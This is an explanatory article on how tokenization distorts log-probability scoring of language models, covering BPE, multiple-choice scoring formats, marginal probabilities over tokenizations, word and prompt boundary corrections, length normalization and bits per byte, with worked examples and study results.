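# Tokenization artifacts in log-probability based evaluation of language models

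## How language models are scored by log-probability

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers can test one by asking it questions and grading what it writes, or by measuring the probability it gives to an existing text, such as one of four possible answers to an exam question. The second method is called log-probability scoring because people usually record the probability as a logarithm. Much of what researchers know about models that haven't yet been turned into chatbots comes from this method.

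A text's log-probability score depends on where the text is cut into tokens as well as on what the model knows. Tokens are the units a language model takes as input, and a separate program cuts the text into them beforehand. A tokenization artifact is a difference between scores that comes from the cutting, or from how an evaluator reads and adjusts the token probabilities, when the model's knowledge and behaviour are the same.

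### Tokens and tokenizers

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a byte (the basic unit of computer storage, enough for one plain English letter). The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. Each token has its own number, and the model receives only these numbers.

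Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data and Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted to machine translation in 2016. The procedure starts with single bytes. It counts every pair of neighbours in a training corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. In a tiny corpus that contains " mask" twice and " mast" once, each with a leading space, the pairs space–m, m–a and a–s occur three times each, s–k twice and s–t once. The first three merges build " mas", and the fourth adds the k. " mask" is then one token, while " mast" takes two, " mas" and "t". The merges depend only on frequency, not on meaning or grammar, so a common surname may be a single token and a rare one five.

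The space belongs to " mask" because most tokenizers first split text into word-sized chunks, leave the space between two words at the front of the second, and merge only inside a chunk. A few newer ones, such as SuperBPE, also merge across chunks. So "mask" at the start of a line and " mask" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens, and the model has to learn from its training data that they are the same word. The same is true of single letters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating models, that the B at the start of a line in a list of options is usually a different token from the B that follows "Answer:" and a space. They put an extra space before every label in the list so that the two match.

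### From next-token probabilities to a score

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities for the next token that add up to 1. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) explains that a single pass through the model yields these probabilities at every position of the input. Checking how well a model predicts a text it did not generate therefore takes little compute.

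The chain rule of probability combines the forecasts. If a prompt x comes before a text y that consists of tokens y₁ to yₘ, then

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, includes one that asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs. The right answer is a breathing mask. Suppose a model gives " breathing" a probability of 0.05 after the question, then gives " mask" a probability of 0.6 after " breathing". The whole answer has probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or −3.00 − 0.51 = −3.51 in natural logarithms. Suppose also that a wrong answer, " lead apron", splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. Its probability is 0.009, and its log-probability is −4.71. The mask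 has the higher log-probability, so it is the model's choice.

Logarithms are convenient in general and necessary for long texts, because the probability of a thousand-token document is usually too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. A computer can easily store the sum of a thousand log-probabilities.

### Letters, answers and corpora

Evaluators have two standard ways to choose which string to score in a multiple-choice question. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows both with the mold question. The symbol ␣ stands for a leading space.

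| | Option-letter scoring | Answer-text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, the four options under the labels A to D, then "Answer:" | The question, then "Answer:" |
| Strings scored | ␣A, ␣B, ␣C, ␣D | ␣safety goggles, ␣breathing mask, ␣rubber gloves, ␣lead apron |
| Length of the correct string | 2 bytes | 15 bytes |

In option-letter scoring, the evaluator needs only the model's probabilities for the token right after the prompt. If " B" has probability 0.55, " A" 0.10, " D" 0.08 and " C" 0.05, the model's answer counts as B. The evaluator ignores the remaining 0.22, which is on tokens that aren't option letters. Option-letter scoring is the most common kind of first-token scoring, which is any method that takes a model's answer from the first token of its reply.

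Answer-text scoring, also known as the cloze formulation, leaves the answer options out of the prompt. The evaluator appends each answer to the prompt separately, runs the model, and adds up the log-probabilities of only the answer's tokens. Scoring four answers can take four passes, though Biderman and colleagues note that a one-token answer needs no pass of its own, because another answer's pass already gives its probability. OpenAI's researchers introduced the format in 2020 to evaluate GPT-3, and Gu and colleagues report that the model performed much better with it than with lettered options. The format is unsuitable for answers such as "none of the above", which refer to options missing from the prompt.

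To score a corpus, the evaluator sums the log-probabilities of all its tokens and divides by some measure of the corpus's size. Dividing by the number of tokens, reversing the sign and exponentiating gives the perplexity. For " lead apron", the average is 4.71 / 3 = 1.57 and the perplexity is about 4.8, roughly the uncertainty of picking among five equally likely tokens. Dividing by bytes instead, with logarithms to base 2, gives bits per byte. Lower is better for both. The same sum can score single sentences. BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

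### Why researchers read probabilities

Grading free text is hard because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness, call this the "Key Problem" of the field and point out that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. A fixed set of answers avoids the problem because the program only has to compare a few numbers. It also saves computing time. A model writes one token at a time, so a 300-token reply takes 300 successive steps, and a person or a second model then has to grade it, while scoring four option letters takes one step.

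Another reason is that base models, which have learned only to predict text, may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. The model can still know the answer, and answer-text scoring can detect this because it only requires the model to predict text. Gu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter base model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. For roughly the first 400 billion training tokens, option-letter accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, while answer-text accuracy already gave a useful signal. After that, the model began to learn the lettered format, and option-letter scoring became more informative.

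Log-probabilities also improve before a model's answers do. A written answer is either right or wrong, and a model can keep getting a hard problem wrong for most of a training run. During that time, the log-probability of the correct solution may climb from −90 to −40, which lets developers see that training is working. Schaeffer and Koyejo rely on earlier work by Schaeffer and others, who found that the log-probability of reference solutions tracks the rate at which models solve such problems as training scales up.

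Interpretability researchers, who study the mechanisms inside a model, typically alter one internal component and measure how far the model's preference between two possible next tokens shifts. They need a measure sensitive to shifts far too small to change what the model would write, so they usually use the logit difference, the raw score of one token minus that of the other. This equals the difference between the two log-probabilities because softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total.

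### Where the method is in use in 2026

Log-probability scoring is now used mainly in research on models with public weights, where anyone with the hardware can compute every number described above. In November 2026 Schaeffer and Koyejo scored 49 released models on MMLU, ARC-Easy and two other benchmarks, once by option letter and once by answer text. Researchers who study tokenizers routinely use corpus scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight publications, three of them from 2026, that present bits per byte or a close relative as a fair measure across tokenizers, though they disagree with that view.

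The strongest commercial models are mostly tested on their written output. They tend to reason at length before they answer, so their first token is seldom the answer, and the companies that sell them have been withdrawing access to log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove log-probability requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, which implies that they still return log-probabilities with reasoning off; GPT-6.1 Sol does not accept it. The changelog's entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November, does not mention log-probabilities. Outsiders have also been losing access to base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for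 two of them, babbage-002 and davinci-002.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later found that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing with the newer models. The reply on Google's forum was that this is intended and applies to all 3.X models. Anthropic accepts Claude requests in OpenAI's format, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page marks both log-probability fields as "Ignored". xAI may provide log-probabilities. Pydantic, which makes software for connecting programs to many companies' models, documents a log-probability setting for xAI's interface, but a third party's documentation is weak evidence of what xAI's current models return.

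The feature that Dong describes returns probabilities only for the token the model chose and its top alternatives. That is enough for option-letter scoring if the letters are among those alternatives, but it doesn't provide scores for an answer text or a corpus that the evaluator supplies. Without such scores, outsiders testing a closed model have to grade its written answers or, as Biderman and colleagues complain, trust the developer's own figures.

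An evaluator with access to the log-probabilities still has three choices to make, and each can change the result even though the model is the same. The first is which token to read. Most vocabularies have separate entries for " B" and "B", and a model that opens its reply with "The" gives its answer at a later token. The second is where to divide the text between prompt and answer. If the prompt ends with a space after "Answer:", the answer has to begin with "breathing" instead of " breathing", a split that was rare in the model's training data. The third is how to handle length. Every extra token adds another negative number to the sum, so a three-token answer tends to score lower than a two-token answer. The evaluator can leave the sum alone, divide it by the number of tokens, characters or bytes, or compare it with the score the same answer gets without the question.

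## From token probabilities to the probability of a text

The chain rule gives the probability of one sequence of tokens. Other token sequences spell the same text, and a model gives them some probability too, but evaluators usually treat the probability of the one sequence as the probability of the text.

### Many token sequences spell one text

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary of six tokens: a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. Four sequences of these tokens spell "cab". The table adds made-up probabilities.

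| Tokenization | Product of token probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.009 | 0.0090 |
| ca, b | 0.006 × 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| c, ab | 0.01 × 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| c, a, b | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.0001 |

Say the tokenizer turns "cab" into the single token. That is then the canonical tokenization, and an evaluator who scores only that sequence gets 0.0090. The probability that the model produces these three letters by any route is 0.0100. This total is the marginal probability. For a text x it is

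P(x) = Σ P(t), summed over every token sequence t that spells x

No term in the sum is negative, so leaving terms out can only lower the result. The canonical score is therefore a lower bound. The difference depends on the share of the text's probability that the canonical sequence t* holds:

log P(x) = log P(t*) − log P(t* | x)

In the example the share is 0.9, so the canonical score is 0.105 too low in natural logarithms.

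A long text has too many possible tokenizations to add up all their probabilities. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 model, and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their own abstract. They also proved that computing the marginal probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Even deciding whether any tokenization exceeds a given probability is NP-complete.

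Whether the marginal is the right target is debatable. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue that it is, because a canonical score mixes the quality of the language model with that of the tokenizer. The canonical score can also be defended. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that canonical scores can add up to less than 1 over all possible texts, and fixes this by conditioning the model on producing only canonical sequences. This divides the score of every complete text by the same constant, without changing their ranking. Ranking complete texts by canonical score is therefore correct for a slightly different model, one that never uses non-canonical tokenizations.

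### How much the canonical score leaves out

Researchers estimate the marginal with importance sampling. They draw K tokenizations from a distribution Q that produces only valid spellings of the text, and compute

P(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ P(tₖ) / Q(tₖ | x)

Dividing by Q corrects for Q drawing some tokenizations more often than others. If Q drew each of the four tokenizations of "cab" with probability 1/4, a single draw would give an estimate of 0.036, 0.0024, 0.0012 or 0.0004. These average 0.0100, but each one is far from that average. The estimate converges in fewer draws when Q is close to the model's own distribution over tokenizations of the text.

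Cao and Rimell took Q from a unigram tokenizer, which assigns a probability to every possible split. They trained one 18-layer Transformer-XL model on English news and another on German news, and scored 128 tokenizations of each test document. On English news held back from training, perplexity per word fell from 22.62 with the canonical tokenization to 22.56 with the best estimate of the marginal. On abstracts from arXiv, a server for scientific papers, it fell from 179.20 to 175.87, or 1.9%, and on German web pages from 194.02 to 192.21, or 0.9%. Percentages of perplexity make the effect look bigger than it is in log-probability, where the average per word on the arXiv abstracts rose only from −5.19 to −5.17, or about 0.4%.

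Some of Cao and Rimell's estimates were worse than the canonical score, which is impossible for a true marginal. Simple sampling gave a perplexity of about 207 on the German web pages. One cause is that the model copies words from earlier in a document, and copying works only if the tokens match. In the arXiv abstracts, a word's average loss (its negative log-probability) was 9.94 at its first appearance, 3.97 when it was repeated with the same tokens and 14.93 when it was repeated with different ones. They got better estimates by tokenizing each word the same way throughout a document.

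Chirkova and colleagues built Q from the language model itself, so their method works with any tokenizer. The method goes through the text in blocks of roughly one word, scores up to 128 tokenizations of each block and samples one in proportion to its probability. They drew 30 tokenizations for each 800-token passage and tested two models, the English GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters and the multilingual BLOOM with 1.7 billion. The table gives some of their results in bits per character.

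| Text | Model | Canonical | Marginal (estimate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, English | GPT-2 | 1.1076 | 1.1026 | 0.45% |
| Twitter | GPT-2 | 1.9610 | 1.9303 | 1.56% |
| White House speeches | GPT-2 | 1.0234 | 1.0029 | 1.99% |
| White House speeches | BLOOM | 0.9022 | 0.9002 | 0.23% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.8001 | 0.7993 | 0.10% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.2432 | 1.2269 | 1.31% |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.6053 | 0.5993 | 0.98% |

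The gap depends on the model as well as the text. For the speeches, it is 2% with one model and 0.2% with the other. Within a text, most of the gap seems to come from a few words. On Wikipedia with GPT-2, Q assigned more than 99.9% of the probability to the canonical tokenization for 90% of the blocks, such as "are" and "larger". It assigned less than half for 0.7% of the blocks, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

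Work on newer models mostly agrees. Geh and colleagues estimated marginals for Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and the non-transformer Mamba-130M and found none meaningfully above the canonical probability. However, they found exceptions among single words. Gemma's tokenizer splits " tongueless" into " tong", "uel" and "ess", which accounts for 47% of the word's probability, while the more sensible split into " tongue" and "less" accounts for 52%. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenization accounts for only 0.04%.

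These estimates may be somewhat low. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) computes a guaranteed lower bound on the non-canonical part. The bound is the summed probability of every tokenization that splits one canonical token in two, plus a random selection, without repeats, of other short tokenizations. With Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models, the kind of importance sampling that Geh and colleagues use gave estimates below this bound in 52% to 83% of cases. The non-canonical part is usually a small fraction of the total, so the error has little effect on the total.

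The canonical score is a poor guide to a text's probability if the model was trained on randomly varied tokenizations, which some developers use so that the model learns how words are built. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) shows that even a perfectly trained model of this kind has a token-level loss that exceeds its text-level loss by at least the tokenizer's entropy, a measure of how random the tokenization is. If the tokenizer chose evenly between two tokenizations for each of 100 words, the gap would be at least 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats.

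In a multiple-choice question, only the differences between the answers' scores matter. In the mold question, " breathing mask" scored −3.51 and " lead apron" −4.71. For the marginal to reverse that order, the canonical tokenization would have to hold less than about 30% of the probability of " lead apron" but nearly all of the probability of " breathing mask". That's unlikely for common words, but it could happen with drug names, for example, or in a language the tokenizer splits poorly.

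Experiments on question answering give little reason to switch from the canonical score to the marginal. Geh and colleagues raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.2 points by adding non-canonical tokenizations, but they tuned the number of samples, and the gain came before the estimate had converged on the marginal. Pohl and colleagues chose answers using only the non-canonical tokenizations, and found the canonical score more accurate in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, with 250 questions per dataset. The largest Gemma 3 model still got 81% on ARC science questions from non-canonical tokenizations alone, against 93% from canonical ones, so non-canonical tokenizations carry plenty of information about the answer, but the canonical score already captures most of it.

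### Where a word ends

A different error arises in computing the probability of a single word. The space usually comes at the front of a token, so " mat" can be the whole word "mat" or the start of "matron", and only the next token shows which.

Suppose that after "I was a" a model gives " mat" a probability of 0.010 and then gives "ron" 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for tokens that start a new word. The usual method of multiplying token probabilities gives the word "mat" 0.010 and "matron" 0.0095. These add up to 0.0195, although the model gave only 0.010 to everything that starts with " mat". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves with an extreme case that such sums can exceed 1. Suppose a model gives probability 1 to some token with a leading space, and then probability 1 to some token without one. The first token alone is a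 possible word with a product of 1, and the two tokens together are another with a product of 1 × 1 = 1, so the probabilities of all words add up to at least 2. The proof shows that the usual calculation can go wrong, but not how often the error is large.

The misplaced probability also distorts the probability of the next word. In "I was a mat in France", the odd word is "mat", but the usual calculation attributes part of its improbability to "in", because "ron" (completing "matron") is very likely after "mat" and leaves less probability for " in".

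Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction, which Oh and Schuler found independently. Write c for the context, t_w for the tokens of the word w, and B for the total probability that the next token starts a new word or ends the text. Then

P(w | c) = P(t_w | c) × B(c, w) / B(c)

With B(c) close to 1, "mat" gets 0.010 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and "matron" keeps nearly all of its 0.0095. The model already computes the needed probabilities, so the correction takes no extra pass. Tokenizers that mark the ends of words usually don't need it. The first word of a text often has no leading space, so it needs a variant of the formula. Researchers also have to decide whether a comma ends a word. The formula assumes that the model gives no probability to non-canonical spellings. Real models give them some, so an exact answer also requires the marginal sum.

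Over a whole sentence the corrections nearly cancel, because the B in one word's numerator is also in the next word's denominator. Only the last factor remains, so perplexity hardly changes. Answer-text scoring usually omits that last factor, so the score of " breathing mask" includes the probability of every longer text that starts with the same tokens, such as " breathing mask filters". If one answer's tokens are the beginning of another's, as with " mat" and " matron", the longer answer can't get a higher unadjusted sum of log-probabilities.

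The correction matters most to linguists, who use a word's surprisal (its negative log-probability) to predict how long people take to read it. Pimentel and Meister reran such an analysis on four English datasets with eleven GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each model and dataset, they measured how much surprisal improved a regression's prediction of reading times. The correction increased this improvement in all 44 comparisons, but only slightly. For the smallest GPT-2, it went from 3.47 to 3.63 on one dataset and from 5.24 to 5.25 on another. Three of the increases were statistically significant on their own, and the pooled increase was significant on each dataset. Larger models still predicted reading times less well, as was already known.

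They also reran a study of why some words are longer than others. One hypothesis, from the linguist George Zipf, ties a word's length to its frequency, while two newer ones tie it to surprisal. Corrected surprisal correlated less with word length than uncorrected surprisal had, which weakened the newer hypotheses a little further. Frequency remained the best predictor.

Oh and Schuler found a larger change with sentences that mislead the reader. In one example, "the room" after "left" looks like the verb's object until "turned" shows that it begins a new clause. People slow down at such points. GPT-2's surprisal was already known to underpredict this slowing, and the correction lowered the prediction further for the two words after "turned". The gap between predicted and actual slowing is therefore wider than earlier studies had reported.

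The two teams' results differ on ordinary reading times. Oh and Schuler's correction made Pythia's surprisal a worse predictor on two datasets, especially for models early in training, while Pimentel and Meister report small improvements on the same two. Oh and Schuler suspect that this is because the regressions include different control variables. If so, the correction's effect on fit is so small that the choice of control variables can change its sign.

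### Where the prompt ends

An evaluator who tokenizes a prompt and an answer separately forces a token boundary between them that may never have occurred in training. *SuperBPE* (2025) gives a minimal example of a tokenizer that has the tokens A, B and AB, and always merges A followed by B into AB. Token B then never follows token A in the tokenized training data, so a model given the prompt "A" will put almost no probability on B, however often the text "AB" occurs in that data.

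A trailing space has the same effect in English. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. When the prompt ended with a space, continuing the proverb required the token "one" without a leading space, which had a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. GPT-2 continued with "ills of the world" instead. A trailing space before an option letter can also change a model's measured accuracy.

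Vieira and colleagues define the problem by a test. If two continuations begin with the same characters, moving those characters into the prompt should not change the relative probability of the continuations. In the proverb example, doing so reverses which continuation is more probable.

In English, evaluators can avoid most of this by ending the prompt after a word or punctuation mark and starting the answer with the space. The tokenizer splits the text there anyway, so no token crosses the boundary. But *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, up to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, and that program code and languages with long compounds have similar problems. When natural-looking prompts ended partway through a token, leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when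 the prompt was cut back to the previous token boundary. Tokenizers that merge across words, such as SuperBPE, cause the same problem at English word boundaries.

A common repair, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed characters. This fixes the proverb, because removing the lone space allows the token " one" again. But it fails on "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer ends with the tokens " wor" and "l". Removing only the "l" leaves " wor" in place, so the model still can't produce the token " world" and writes "worlwide" instead.

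### Turning a token model into a character model

The general solution is to condition on the characters of the prompt and let the tokens vary. Vieira and colleagues do this with what they call a covering: all token sequences that spell the prompt, or that run past its end only within their last token. For "Hello, worl" the covering has 36,608 members, and one of them, "Hello", "," and " world", holds 98% of the probability. The probability that a text starts with a given string is the sum over the string's covering. The algorithm builds the covering one character at a time:

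1. Begin with an empty token sequence, whose probability is 1.
2. Take the next character of the string. Where a sequence already runs past that position, keep it only if it has the right character there.
3. Where a sequence ends just before that position, extend it with every token that begins with the right character, and multiply the probabilities.
4. Group the sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token. Keep the K most probable groups and drop the rest.
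5. Repeat until the string ends, then add up the probabilities that remain.

The sum for "Hello, world" divided by the sum for "Hello, worl" is the probability that the next character is "d". To generate text, the program draws a sequence from the covering in proportion to its probability, then samples the following tokens from the model as usual.

The method is exact without step 4, but the computation can grow exponentially with the length of the string. Step 4 makes the computation proportional to the string's length times K times the vocabulary size. Vieira and colleagues measured speed and error on the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, using one GPU. The error is the average Jensen–Shannon distance (zero for identical predictions) between the next-byte probabilities and those obtained with K = 128.

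| K | Llama-3.2-1B, bytes per second | Error | phi-4 (14 billion parameters), bytes per second | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 115 | 0.00025 | 21 | 0.00065 |
| 8 | 65 | 0.00004 | 17 | 0.00004 |
| 32 | 21 | 0.00004 | 7.9 | 0.00003 |
| 128 | 4.9 | (reference) | 2.4 | (reference) |

Raising K above 8 brings little further improvement, though the reference used for comparison is itself an approximation. At K = 8, the small Llama model needs over four hours to process a million bytes, which is practical for a benchmark of short answers but slow for a large corpus. Models trained on random tokenizations would need a much larger K, because their probability is spread over many token sequences. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) presents ByteSampler, another solution to the boundary problem, and *Are you going to finish that?* confirms that recent exact methods work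 on realistic prompts.

One of Vieira and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the small gaps that others measured. On the same 4,000 bytes, their method lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte, and the scores of the three other models they tested by 17% to 19%. They explain that models give non-negligible probability to non-canonical tokenizations, and that the most likely tokenization of the passage is often one of these. But a difference of 0.12 bits per byte adds up to about 500 bits over the passage, which would leave the canonical tokenization with about one part in 2⁵⁰⁰ of the passage's probability. Chirkova and colleagues found a gap of under half a percent on Wikipedia with GPT-2, and Vieira and colleagues themselves write that probability tends to concentrate on canonical tokenizations. The two studies used different models, and 4,000 bytes is a very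 small sample. Until someone repeats the measurement on more text, the gaps of 0.1% to 2% are the better guide for models with a fixed tokenizer.

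## What length normalization and bits per byte measure

Long texts nearly always score lower than short ones, so evaluators usually correct for length before comparing answers or models. There are several ways to do this, and the method used can change which answer counts as a model's choice and which model looks better.

### Four scores for one answer

L is an answer's log-probability after the question, and L₀ is its log-probability after a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:" alone. *Multiple choice normalization in LM evaluation* (Leo Gao, 2021), a blog post from the research group EleutherAI, describes four ways to rank answers with these numbers. The last column gives the names that EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness uses for the resulting accuracies.

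| Score | Formula | Name in the Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | L | acc |
| Per token | L / number of tokens | none |
| Per byte | L / number of bytes | acc_norm |
| PMI | L − L₀ | acc_mutual_info |

The raw sum of token log-probabilities ranks answers by how likely the model is to write exactly that text next. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, n, corresponds to taking the nth root of the answer's probability, so the per-token score ranks answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. The per-byte score uses the number of bytes as n instead, so it ranks answers by their geometric mean probability per byte.

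PMI normalization measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. By Bayes' rule, log P(a | q) − log P(a) equals log P(q | a) − log P(q), and P(q) is the same for every answer. If the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, PMI therefore picks the answer that would make the question most probable, however rare that answer is in general. Gu and colleagues use it for benchmarks with oddly worded answers, such as "Whirlpool bath" where most people would write "Bathtub". PMI requires an extra pass through the model for each answer, while the other three scores come from the same pass. OpenAI's researchers used per-token scores for most of GPT-3's benchmarks and PMI for three, and Gao notes that the only reason they gave for the exceptions was better performance.

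Gao and Biderman and colleagues, who all worked on the Harness, describe acc_norm as dividing by the answer's length in bytes, while Gu and colleagues and Schaeffer and Koyejo describe it as dividing by the length in characters. The two counts are equal in plain English text. They also give the same ranking if every character in every answer takes three bytes, as Chinese characters usually do, because a constant factor doesn't change the order. The ranking could differ only when the answers mix the two kinds of characters. Gu and colleagues also count the space in front of the answer, which makes little difference to a long answer but raises the length of "no" from two characters to three.

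### Two answers, different winners

Suppose that, given a question, a model assigns a log-probability of −6 to answer X, which is 2 tokens (12 bytes) long, and −8 to answer Y, which is 4 tokens (14 bytes) long. Without the question, it assigns −7 to X and −12 to Y.

| Score | X | Y | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −6 | −8 | X |
| Per token | −6 / 2 = −3 | −8 / 4 = −2 | Y |
| Per byte | −6 / 12 = −0.50 | −8 / 14 = −0.57 | X |
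| PMI | −6 + 7 = 1 | −8 + 12 = 4 | Y |

Y wins on PMI because the question makes it about 55 (e⁴) times as probable, while X becomes only 2.7 times as probable. Y loses per byte because it is only two bytes longer than X, and it would win if it were 17 bytes long.

A second model could give each answer the same total log-probability as the first model, but have a tokenizer that splits X into 4 tokens instead of 2. X's per-token score would then rise from −3 to −1.5, which beats Y's −2. Per-token scoring would therefore select X instead of Y, even though the two models agree on each answer's probability. The other three scores would not change.

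Per-token scoring favours answers that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. When a tokenizer cuts a rare name into five pieces, the first one or two usually account for most of the improbability, and the rest are nearly certain once the model has read the beginning. These near-certain pieces add almost nothing to the summed log-probability but increase the token count it is divided by, which raises the average.

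### The dispute over per-token scores

Gao rejects per-token scores because two models that give every text the same probability should get the same result, and with per-token scores they may not. The Harness doesn't report per-token accuracy because its designers want every task to be independent of the tokenizer.

OLMES (Gu et al.) replies that the argument isn't relevant, because normalization only has to rank one model's answers to one question, and the tokenizer is the same for all of them. It adds that dividing by characters has odd effects of its own. In BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, both answers are single tokens, so there is no difference in token length to correct. Per-character scoring still favors "yes" because it has one more letter than "no". Suppose a model gives " no" a probability of 0.50 and " yes" 0.45. Counting the leading spaces, " no" scores −0.69 / 3 = −0.23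 and " yes" scores −0.80 / 4 = −0.20, so the less probable answer wins. With " no" at 0.50, " yes" wins whenever its probability is above 0.40.

The reply answers only part of Gao's objection. A ranking within one model is well defined, but people mostly compute accuracy to compare models, and in the example above two models with identical probabilities would get different marks on the same question. Gu and colleagues make a stronger argument with BoolQ. A score that doesn't depend on the tokenizer can still be a poor guide to the model's answer, because the number of letters in a word has nothing to do with whether it is true.

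OLMES never prescribes per-token scores. Based on tests with 15 models, it uses per-character scores for five of its ten benchmarks, PMI for three, and the raw sum for BoolQ and WinoGrande. In WinoGrande, the options go into the prompt and the scored continuation is the same for both, so normalization cannot change the result. OLMES also reports that per-token and per-character scores differ little when the answers are long or similar in length.

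The raw sum is biased too. Several experiments have shown that it favours short answers. It also measures the probability of one exact wording, which can be low even when the model assigns a high probability to the idea, because that probability is spread over many possible wordings.

### From perplexity to bits per byte

With a corpus there is usually nothing to rank except models, so Gu and colleagues' defence of per-token averages doesn't apply. Suppose two models each need 700 bits for a text of 1,000 bytes, meaning that each gives it a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200. The first model averages 2.8 bits per token, a perplexity of 7.0, and the second averages 3.5 bits, a perplexity of 11.3. They predict the text equally well, but the second looks much worse because its 700 bits are divided among fewer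 tokens. Hugging Face, which publishes a widely used library for running language models, warns in its *Transformers documentation* that tokenization directly affects perplexity.

Bits per byte replaces the number of tokens with a number that belongs to the text:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(corpus) / bytes = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

Both models in the example get 0.7 bits per byte, so a compression program that used either model's predictions could store the text in about 700 bits, or 88 bytes instead of 1,000. The Harness also reports perplexity per byte, which is 2 to the power of the bits per byte, and perplexity per word. All three metrics rank models in the same order on a given corpus.

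A corpus's bits per byte can be calculated by dividing total bits by total bytes or by averaging the scores of individual documents, and the results can differ. If a model's loss is 200 bits on a 100-byte document and 450 bits on a 900-byte document, dividing the totals gives 0.65 bits per byte, while averaging the two documents' scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gives 1.25. The average overweights short documents. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that, unless all documents have the same length, the model with the best expected average also exaggerates the probability of short documents instead of matching the true distribution.

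Marin, a project that trains language models, describes a typical comparison across tokenizers in its *perplexity gap analysis*. Two models score the same documents, each with its own tokenizer, and the software assigns each token's loss to the bytes the token covers. Researchers can then see where in the data one model has a higher loss than the other. Marin calls this scoring "tokenizer-independent".

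Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, recommend bits per byte when tokenizers must differ, but they call it a partial solution and prefer to train all models with the same vocabulary. Their reason is that the score leaves out non-canonical tokenizations. This is a weak reason to distrust the metric, because those tokenizations usually have very little probability.

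Comparing languages by bits per byte has a more serious problem, unrelated to tokens. The same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others, largely because the standard encoding uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and three for a letter in many Asian scripts. *Explaining and Mitigating* (2025) cites "byte premiums" of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, meaning that a text in these languages needs that many times the bytes of an equivalent text in a reference language. If a model needs 700 bits for a 1,000-byte English text and 700 bits for its 3,510-byte Burmese translation, it scores 0.70 bits per byte in English and 0.20 in Burmese. The Burmese score is lower because the translation has more bytes, even though the model is no better at predicting it.

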